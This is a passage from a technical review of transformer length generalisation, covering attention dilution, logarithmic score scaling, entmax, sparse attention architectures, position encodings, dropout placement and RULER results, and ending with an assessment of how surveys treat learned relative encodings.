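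The model leaves out position and learned matrices, so it can be used to estimate how fast the multiplier should grow but not which value to use. The rate also depends on the model's assumptions. If the scores are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the threshold grows only with the square root of ln n. Chen, Lin and colleagues also present their result as support for YaRN's multiplier, which grows with the square of the logarithm and so, by their own analysis, would eventually become too large.

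*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) gives direct evidence from HypeNet, a hybrid model with a fixed encoding. Without scaling, the model generalised poorly to longer needle tests. Multiplying all scores by 1.5 helped somewhat, and a multiplier that grew with the logarithm of position helped most.

*AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a uniform multiplier is not enough because heads have different requirements. Vasylenko and colleagues, whose NAPE encoding leaves half of the heads without a distance penalty, let each head in a 120-million-parameter model learn its own multiplier. The heads learned clearly different patterns, and a simple logarithm fitted many of them badly.

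### Sparse attention

Another remedy is to give irrelevant tokens no weight at all. Vasylenko and colleagues replace the softmax with a function called entmax. In its simplest form, the weight of a token with score s is

a = max(0, s − τ)

where the threshold τ makes the weights add up to 1. For scores of 3, 2.5 and 1, τ is 2.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Adding a thousand tokens with a score of 1 changes nothing. With a softmax, the same addition would cut the first token's weight from 57% to 0.7%.

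Entmax has the opposite problem when many tokens are relevant. Scores tend to spread out as a text gets longer, and entmax with a fixed setting may then discard too many tokens. The adaptive version multiplies the scores by δ + β(ln n)^γ before applying entmax. Each head computes β and γ from the current token, and γ can be negative, which makes the multiplier fall with length.

The table compares four kinds of attention, all with NAPE. The training length was 64 tokens for lookup and sorting, and 2,048 for the needle tests. Scores are percentages.

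| Attention | Key lookup, 65,536 tokens | Sorting, 256 | Easier needle test, 16,384 | Harder needle test, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Softmax with logarithmic scaling | 26.7 | 0 | 75.2 | 14.8 |
| Entmax | 9.3 | 57.8 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Adaptive entmax | 95.3 | 79.7 | 97.4 | 25.4 |

Exact zeros alone did little for retrieval, since entmax without the adaptive multiplier was far behind scaled softmax on three of the four tests. Entmax with the multiplier did best on every test. But no method could sort 512 tokens, and the low scores on the harder needle test suggest that dilution was not the only obstacle.

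Sparse attention can also select whole documents. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers scoring documents first and keeping only a shortlist, so tokens in the other documents never enter the softmax. The model then depends on the shortlist containing the right document.

### Four encodings in one architecture

In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (November 2026), Hu and colleagues compared both encodings and attention architectures. They trained models of 345 million parameters on about 30 billion tokens, in sequences of 8,192 tokens, and tested them on three RULER tasks: finding a single needle, finding one key among many, and variable tracking. Each task had 100 examples at each length, up to 524,288 tokens.

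The first comparison used HiLS, a sparse architecture that divides text into chunks of 63 tokens and adds a landmark token to each. In every layer, a query retrieves up to 32 chunks and also attends to the latest 512 tokens, so it attends to at most about 2,500 tokens, however long the text is. HiLS combines the results from the chunks, giving more weight to those with higher retrieval scores.

Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers on the single-needle, multi-key and variable-tracking tasks, in that order. K stands for 1,024 tokens.

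| Input length | HiLS with HoPE | HiLS with T5 bias | HiLS with NoPE | HiLS with RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100 / 91 / 73 | 100 / 95 / 81 | 99 / 91 / 77 | 100 / 65 / 53 |
| 16K | 100 / 85 / 65 | 100 / 90 / 73 | 92 / 66 / 43 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 32K | 100 / 89 / 67 | 99 / 88 / 59 | 44 / 16 / 6 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 128K | 100 / 88 / 69 | 97 / 64 / 35 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 256K | 99 / 87 / 63 | 92 / 57 / 30 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
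| 512K | 99 / 91 / 52 | 96 / 66 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

HoPE, the version that leaves slow pairs unrotated, kept 92% of its average score at 64 times the training length. T5's bias was the best encoding at 8K, and the model using it still found single needles at 512K but lost much of its accuracy on the other two tasks. The bias's shared last bucket should cause less dilution here than in an ordinary transformer, because HiLS limits how many tokens a query can attend to.

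RoPE scored zero at 16K. When Hu and colleagues applied YaRN to the same model without retraining, its scores rose to 100, 65 and 20 at 16K, and were 71, 27 and 2 at 128K. In a transformer with full attention, where every token can attend to all earlier ones, YaRN raised RoPE's scores from zero to 99, 93 and 21 at 16K, and to 44, 39 and 1 at 128K. Unfamiliar angles are probably the main cause of the collapse, but YaRN also multiplies the attention scores, so some of the recovery may come from reduced dilution of attention.

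### NoPE can overfit to position

NoPE has no angles or penalties that could become unfamiliar, yet it had lost most of its accuracy by 32K. To find out why, Hu and colleagues trained small networks called probes to read each token's absolute position from the model's internal vectors. They measured how much smaller a probe's error was than the error from always guessing the same position.

The probes reduced the error by 40.3% for NoPE, 33.4% for T5's bias and 14.3% for HoPE after 10,000 training steps, and by 47.5%, 36.7% and 14.9% after 30,000. Over the same period, NoPE's average retrieval score rose from 82.3 to 88.7 at 8K but fell from 42.0 to 1.0 at 128K. The model seems to have learned position patterns that fit the first 8,192 tokens and then increasingly relied on them.

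For NoPE, the probes trained on the first 8K also stayed fairly accurate up to about 16K in the middle layers and got worse towards 32K, much like its retrieval scores. But the probes for T5's bias followed the same pattern, and the model with that bias still found 99% of single needles at 32K. A probe can show that vectors contain position information, but not that the model uses it. A stronger test would remove this information and check whether retrieval recovers.

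### Four architectures with one encoding

The second comparison used HoPE throughout and varied the attention architecture. HoPE rotated only pairs with wavelengths of up to 4,096 tokens, so every rotating pair completed at least two turns within the training length. Unfamiliar angles therefore can't explain the differences below.

| Input length | Full attention | DashAttention | NSA | HiLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
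| 8K | 100 / 99 / 54 | 85 / 45 / 40 | 89 / 58 / 33 | 100 / 91 / 73 |
| 16K | 99 / 92 / 16 | 71 / 18 / 13 | 61 / 24 / 3 | 100 / 85 / 65 |
| 32K | 75 / 4 / 5 | 13 / 1 / 7 | 25 / 10 / 5 | 100 / 89 / 67 |
| 128K | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 0 | 100 / 88 / 69 |
| 512K | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 91 / 52 |

Native Sparse Attention (NSA) selects a fixed number of blocks, as HiLS does, but scores them using compressed summaries. DashAttention selects blocks with entmax and can choose more as the text gets longer. Both were already weaker than HiLS at 8K, so part of the gap is not due to length. Xiang Hu, one of the researchers, also led the work that introduced HiLS.

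Hu and colleagues measured dilution through the entropy of the attention weights:

H = −Σⱼ a(j) ln a(j)

Weights spread equally over N tokens have an entropy of ln N. With full attention, average entropy rose from 4.44 at 8K to 7.07 at 64K, which corresponds to equal attention over about 85 and 1,180 tokens. They then applied logarithmic scaling without retraining the model, multiplying each query past position 8,192 by

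1 + 0.1 ln(position / 8,192)

This factor is only 1.28 at 128K, but it made a large difference.

| Full attention with HoPE | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without scaling | 99 / 92 / 17 | 75 / 4 / 5 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| With scaling | 100 / 98 / 19 | 100 / 97 / 18 | 100 / 83 / 21 | 98 / 48 / 6 |

The weights and the encoding were identical in both rows, so dilution must have caused most of the failure on the needle tasks. Variable tracking hardly recovered, and its score had already dropped from 54 at 8K to 17 at 16K. Chaining several statements evidently adds another difficulty.

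### Why stable attention isn't enough

Entropy measures how concentrated attention is, regardless of where it goes. A head that puts all its weight on the wrong block has the same entropy as one that puts it all on the right block. From 8K to 64K, entropy changed by an average of 0.20 in HiLS, 0.31 in NSA, 1.38 in DashAttention and 2.64 in full attention. NSA's entropy was almost as stable as HiLS's, but its retrieval failed much earlier.

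A fixed limit on selected blocks keeps the amount of attended text constant, but the number of candidates grows with the length of the text. HiLS chooses among about 130 blocks in a text of 8K tokens and about 8,300 in one of 512K. Hu and colleagues therefore checked how often the block with the required evidence ranked first in at least one layer, and how often it ranked in the top eight. The table gives the results for the multi-key task, in per cent.

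| Model | First, 8K | First, 64K | Top eight, 8K | Top eight, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiLS with HoPE | 91.0 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 100 |
| HiLS with T5 bias | 74.0 | 76.0 | 93.5 | 100 |
| HiLS with NoPE | 78.5 | 27.5 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| HiLS with RoPE | 71.5 | 2.5 | 93.5 | 13.5 |
| NSA with HoPE | 32.0 | 5.5 | 78.5 | 26.5 |
| DashAttention with HoPE | 29.0 | 3.0 | 82.5 | 14.5 |

With NoPE, HiLS still retrieved the right block but seldom ranked it first. HiLS weights each block by its retrieval score, so a lower-ranked block contributes less to the answer. With RoPE, the right block usually dropped out of the top eight. The encoding therefore affects which text the model selects as well as how it attends within that text.

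However, ranking doesn't explain every result. In single-needle tests at 8K, NSA ranked the right block first in only 29% of cases but answered 89% correctly. Its accuracy was closer to how often the block ranked in the top eight. With NoPE at 32K, HiLS ranked the right block first in 91% of single-needle tests but answered only 44% correctly. This measure counts a success if even one layer ranks the block first, so the other layers may have ranked it lower.

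### Training longer can make length generalisation worse

NoPE's decline between 10,000 and 30,000 steps is part of a wider pattern. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models with NAPE on 40 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. They saved checkpoints during training and tested them on RULER at 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Accuracy at these lengths rose and then fell, although the encoding and training data stayed the same.

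Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step, usually to prevent overfitting, made the decline much worse. With it, performance on longer inputs peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 of about 80,000 steps, then collapsed. Without it, performance peaked 55% higher, at 44,000 steps, but still fell to almost half that level by the end. One possible reason is that focused attention needs large query and key weights, which weight decay discourages, but the paper does not test this.

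Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues describe the decline as overfitting to the training length. Lin and colleagues had suspected the same in the Forgetting Transformer, where more training often made retrieval from longer texts worse. The problem also occurs without softmax attention. Mamba2, a recurrent model that doesn't use it, also generalised worse with weight decay and better with dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the model to zero during training.

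### Where to put dropout

With a dropout rate of p, each number has a probability p of becoming zero, and the remaining ones are divided by 1 − p to keep the average the same. Many transformers apply dropout to the output of a layer before adding it to the running vector for each token. The next step is a normalisation, which divides that vector by its root mean square. Because dropout raises the mean square, normalisation shrinks the vector more in training than in use. The average input to the next layer in training, as a fraction of its value in use, is about

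(1 + κp / (1 − p))^(−1/2)

where κ compares the mean square of the layer's output with that of the whole vector. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the average is 9% lower in training than in use.

Applying dropout after normalisation, just before the next matrix multiplication, removes this difference but still increases the inputs' variance during training. A variant called VPAD (variance-preserving affine dropout) also rescales and shifts the inputs to keep their variance the same.

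In the models trained from scratch, VPAD and the adaptive form of entmax each helped, and combining them helped more. The table gives average RULER scores.

| Attention and training | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, weight decay | 40.4 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Softmax, VPAD | 44.2 | 34.8 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Adaptive entmax, weight decay | 44.0 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
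| Adaptive entmax, VPAD | 48.1 | 37.3 | 21.6 | 13.5 |

The VPAD models were trained with dropout and without weight decay, so their advantage combines the effects of both changes. In this experiment, changing the training helped softmax models more than changing the attention function did.

Zhou and colleagues had found the opposite in their work on addition, where a dropout rate of 0.2 severely harmed length generalisation. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues attribute the harm to the usual placement of dropout before normalisation, but they did not repeat the addition experiment with dropout in the new position.

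### Retrieval at 64 times the training length

The largest test used a checkpoint of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, trained only on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. SmolLM3 uses rotary encoding in some layers and no position encoding in the others. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues restricted the rotary layers to the latest 4,096 tokens and let the other layers attend to the whole text. They then trained the model on another billion tokens at the original length. All dropout rows below use a rate of 0.3.

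| Further training | Single needle, 8K | 16K | 128K | 256K | RULER, 4K | 8K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| No dropout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

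Models could still retrieve at 256K, 64 times the training length, only on the easiest needle test and only with heavy dropout after normalisation. With a dropout rate of 0.2, accuracy was 36.6% for ordinary dropout and 49.4% for VPAD. With a rate of 0.1, both were at zero. Even in the best model, the full RULER score fell by about two-thirds between 4K and 32K. Heavy dropout also lowered the RULER score at the training length, from 83.5 to 77.8 with VPAD, and average accuracy on short benchmarks, from 68.8 to 67.2.

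The result also depends on how the model handles position. The rotary layers attended to at most 4,096 tokens, so they never processed a rotation angle unseen in training. Even with this limit, the model scored zero at 8K without dropout. The study did not test dropout with rotary layers that attended to the whole text.

HELMET's test of learning from many examples in the prompt shows how much scaling adds to dropout. For this test, the researchers trained a similar model on 1.5 billion tokens in sequences of 8K. At 512K, it scored 68.0 with VPAD alone and 76.2 with VPAD and a learned multiplier on attention scores. The released SmolLM3 model, trained on about 100 billion additional tokens and extended with YaRN, scored 57.4. At 128K, however, the released model scored higher, with 83.3 against 74.1.

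### Comparing encodings fairly

These experiments make it hard to attribute a result on long inputs to the encoding alone. At 128K, HoPE's single-needle score is 0 with full attention, 98 with the same weights and scaled queries, and 100 in HiLS. A researcher who tested only the first version would conclude that HoPE fails, but might attribute the whole result to HoPE after testing only HiLS. When Chen, Lv and colleagues introduced HoPE, its copying accuracy fell on longer inputs, and dilution may have caused some of that drop.

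How well an encoding appears to work can also depend on how long the model is trained. NoPE in HiLS averaged 42.0 at 128K after 10,000 steps and 1.0 after 30,000, so a short experiment would have made it look far better. This may be one reason NoPE does well in studies of small models on artificial tasks. A fairer comparison would test each encoding at several checkpoints, with and without logarithmic scaling, and report the weight decay and dropout settings.

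The encoding still matters, since changing it alone in HiLS raised the single-needle score at 512K from 0 to 99. But the models that did well on long inputs combined an encoding that avoids unfamiliar angles with some control over dilution, a reliable way to select text, or training that limited overfitting to length.

It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models and ordinary documents. Hu and colleagues used models of 345 million parameters and converted 5% of the training examples into RULER-style tasks, so the models were trained on the kind of retrieval tested. When scoring each answer, they also gave the model its correct earlier tokens, so one mistake could not lead to others. The SmolLM3 experiments included more realistic tasks, and the gains there were smaller. On questions about long documents, VPAD scored 18.6 at 32K, compared with 6.7 for the model trained with weight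 decay.

Needle tests also favour remedies that concentrate attention, because the answer is in one place. Finding the most frequent words in a long list requires attention to the whole list, and sharper or sparser attention could make that harder. RULER includes such tasks, but Hu and colleagues did not use them, and Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues report only the average over all RULER tasks.

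## What surveys conclude about learned relative encodings

According to Lee, two surveys emphasise that learned relative encodings able to generalise beyond the training length "remain an open problem", especially on tasks that demand exact answers. These are Zhao and colleagues' survey of position encodings and *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model*, by Liu and colleagues. Lee presents PRISM as an answer to this problem.

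Both surveys treat length generalisation as unsolved, which covers learned relative encodings. Lee could fairly infer the claim from this, but neither survey states it. Neither treats learned encodings as a separate problem or lists exact algorithmic tasks among its open questions.

Lee may have relied on an early version of the first survey. The PRISM paper says that survey covers encodings up to 2023, but the October 2024 version also covers DAPE and CoPE, both from 2024. Lee also says the second survey covers a range of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, although that survey discusses contexts of up to millions of tokens.

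### Learned and fixed encodings

In their overview, Zhao and colleagues mark Shaw's distance vectors, T5's bias, KERPLE, FIRE and DAPE as learnable, and ALiBi, Sandwich and RoPE as not. Their conclusions, however, compare RoPE with encodings that add a bias to the attention score, a group that includes both learned and fixed encodings. They think biases extrapolate well but can't represent distance patterns as complex as RoPE can.

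They come closest to judging the effect of learning when they say that ALiBi's lack of learned parameters "may also contribute" to its good extrapolation. The perplexities they collected from earlier papers give this little support. Each cell in the table below shows the perplexity at the training length, then at about twice that length.

| Text and training length | T5 bias (learned) | ALiBi (fixed) | RoPE (fixed) |
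|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, 512 | 19.65 / 18.79 | 19.73 / 18.73 | 20.07 / 21.37 |
| WikiText-103, 1,024 | 18.80 / 18.34 | 18.66 / 18.05 | 19.33 / 31.17 |
| Web pages, 512 | 22.6 / 22.2 | 22.8 / 23.3 | 23 / 61 |
| Scientific papers, 512 | 5.16 / 4.91 | 5.25 / 5.41 | 5.25 / 16.02 |

On the longer inputs, ALiBi does slightly better on WikiText-103, and T5's learned bias does better on the other two collections. T5's bias improves with length in every row. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because the tests stop at twice the training length and measure perplexity. In KERPLE's longer tests, T5's bias was getting worse by the time inputs reached eight times the training length.

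*Thus Spake* gives most of its discussion of length extrapolation to RoPE. It covers KERPLE, FIRE, DAPE, CoPE and BiPE in about a sentence each, without assessing how well they work. BiPE (bilevel positional encoding) gives each token an absolute position within its segment, such as a sentence, and encodes the distance between segments separately. The tenth word of a sentence has position 10 wherever the sentence is. Longer texts mostly contain more sentences rather than longer ones, so positions within sentences stay in the range seen in training, but distances between sentences can still be longer than any in training.

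Two more surveys separate learned from fixed encodings but draw no conclusions about the difference. *A Survey on Transformer Context Extension* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides biases into learnable ones, such as T5's, and predefined ones, such as ALiBi's. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) marks which encodings have trained parameters and groups CoPE and DAPE separately because they depend on the content of the text.

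### What the surveys leave open

Zhao and colleagues' main open question, which is broader than Lee's, is when, or even whether, transformers extrapolate in real use, and whether existing methods help. One reason this is unresolved is that most methods avoid unfamiliar positions instead of handling them. The theory is also incomplete, since Qin and colleagues' convergence condition defines extrapolation in terms of perplexity.

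Zhao and colleagues also argue that the problem starts inside the context window. They tested Vicuna, a chat model with a window of 16,000 tokens, on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. It scored 31.2 on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens and 17.7 on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000. Its score on code completion hardly changed over the same range, going from 56.1 to 57.7. The questions with longer inputs may have been harder, as they acknowledge, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone.

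*Thus Spake* ends with ten unanswered questions, the second of which is about position encoding, specifically the design of RoPE. Rescaled RoPE models can keep perplexity steady at unlimited length or stay accurate on tasks up to a finite length, but no rescaling method keeps them accurate at unlimited length. Liu and colleagues attribute this limit to the conflict between fast and slow rotations described earlier, and to attention dilution.

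The conflict between rotations is specific to RoPE, but dilution also affects learned biases such as FIRE's, so part of the question also applies to learned relative encodings. Liu and colleagues don't say this, but they ask whether there are better alternatives to RoPE's design and cite KERPLE as one attempt. This is the closest their survey comes to Lee's claim.

The third question, on perplexity, matters for learned encodings because much of the evidence for KERPLE, FIRE and DAPE consists of perplexities. Researchers measure how much a model gains from distant text by comparing its perplexity on the full text with its perplexity on a short context. Liu and colleagues point out flaws in both usual ways of shortening the context. Cutting the text into chunks breaks connections that cross a boundary, while a sliding window still lets in information from further back.

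The surveys disagree about how serious this problem is. *Thus Spake* sees much room for improvement, whereas *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* concludes that recent work has restored perplexity as an effective measure. The second view rests on two results described earlier. Perplexity tracks task scores among extensions of a single base model, and it also tracks them across different models when computed only over tokens that need distant text. Neither result supports comparing separately trained models by ordinary perplexity.

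*A Survey on Transformer Context Extension* makes the bluntest statement, that methods which train on short texts and excel on long ones "haven't emerged". It lists this as an open problem and uses the phrase "Train Short, Test Long", the title of the 2021 paper that introduced ALiBi. Since the survey also covers ALiBi, the statement makes sense only if excelling means more than keeping perplexity steady. It applies to all position encodings, including learned ones, but it is only two sentences long and has no test results to support it.

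| Survey | Literature covered | Kinds of task | What it calls unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Up to 2024 | Language modelling and long-text tasks; artificial tasks only briefly | Whether transformers extrapolate in real use, how to measure it, and how to make models use long contexts |
| *Thus Spake* | Up to early 2025 | Language modelling, retrieval, question answering, summaries, code, reasoning | RoPE's design, the value of perplexity, and eight other questions |
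| *Transformer Context Extension* | Up to early 2025 | Question answering, retrieval, long arithmetic, code, text generation | Training on short texts for use on long ones, among other problems |
| *Comprehensive Survey* | Up to early 2025 | Long-text understanding and generation, and many applications | The gap between advertised and effective context length, and its causes inside the model |

### Exact tasks

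The second half of Lee's claim, about exact algorithmic tasks, has less support. Zhao and colleagues focus on extending the context of language models in practical use and, for lack of space, discuss artificial tasks only briefly. They report that transformers often fail on longer versions of such tasks, whether trained from scratch, fine-tuned or given examples in the prompt. In a 2022 study they cite, more data, larger models and more computation did not help after fine-tuning. Writing out intermediate steps did help when the examples were in the prompt.

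The same discussion also includes successes, such as the work on 100-digit addition described earlier, which combined FIRE, a learned relative encoding, with index hints and randomised positions. The result doesn't show that a learned encoding is enough by itself, but it makes this survey a poor source for the claim that the problem was untouched. Zhao and colleagues instead conclude from such studies that position encoding is "crucial but by no means the sole component" of extrapolation.

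They propose a standard benchmark that gives exact tasks a larger role. They want a test in which the answer doesn't depend on particular positions, the model needs the whole input, and longer inputs are no harder in other respects. The needle test falls short because the model doesn't need the whole input. They suggest long chains of additions and subtractions with small numbers, such as 3 + 5 − 6 + 4 − 1, where the running totals are 8, 2, 6 and 5. Skipping any number would make the answer wrong.

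This arithmetic task would be a good test of whether a model can use a whole text, but a poor one for comparing distance encodings. As long as each number keeps its sign, the order of the terms doesn't affect the total. A model could find the answer by counting how often each signed number occurs, which only requires it to connect each number with the sign just before it. A task such as reversing a string would test position more directly.

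*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* is closer to Lee's subject than either survey Lee cites. In discussing future directions, it notes that language models fail to align digits when they add numbers longer than those in training, and asks which parts of the model cause this and whether knowing this could improve extrapolation. It also notes that researchers have found neurons that respond to a token's absolute position, and asks whether the same holds for relative encodings. These questions are about how models use position information, and apply to both fixed and learned encodings. The survey also predicts that better position encodings will improve extrapolation, but does not specify what kind.

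Lee's own comparison of earlier methods is better evidence of a gap than the surveys are. It classes DAPE and BiPE as learned distances, and lists per-token accuracy for DAPE and question-answering and summarisation scores on long documents for BiPE. Neither measures exact match on algorithmic tasks, which supports the narrower claim that few researchers had tested learned distances by that standard.

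### What a survey can establish

All four surveys list several learned relative encodings, but none recommends one as a general solution for long inputs. All four describe RoPE as the usual choice, even though it extrapolates poorly without modification. If a learned encoding had been widely accepted as reliable beyond its training length by early 2025, at least one of the surveys would probably have reported it.

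It is much harder for a survey to show that no such method exists. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their survey leaves out some related work and may miss the latest developments. Zhao and colleagues mostly compare principles rather than detailed results, because the field has no standard benchmark, and they warn that the perplexities they collected may not be comparable across datasets. The surveys also draw on many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

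Later experiments can change how well a method appears to work, even if every survey covers it. All four surveys include T5's bias, which dates from 2019. In November 2026, *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* reported that this bias, used with a new form of sparse attention, succeeded with single needles at 64 times the training length. Surveys that classify methods by encoding can easily miss such a result because they tend to assess an encoding separately from the attention mechanism that uses it.

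More recent surveys have not made learned encodings a central question either. The abstract of *Position Encoding in Transformers* (August 2026) names the early learned schemes, including Shaw's vectors and T5's bias, but not KERPLE, FIRE or DAPE. The context-extension methods it lists all rescale RoPE. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) criticises fixed biases, which is an argument for learning them but not evidence that learned biases generalise.
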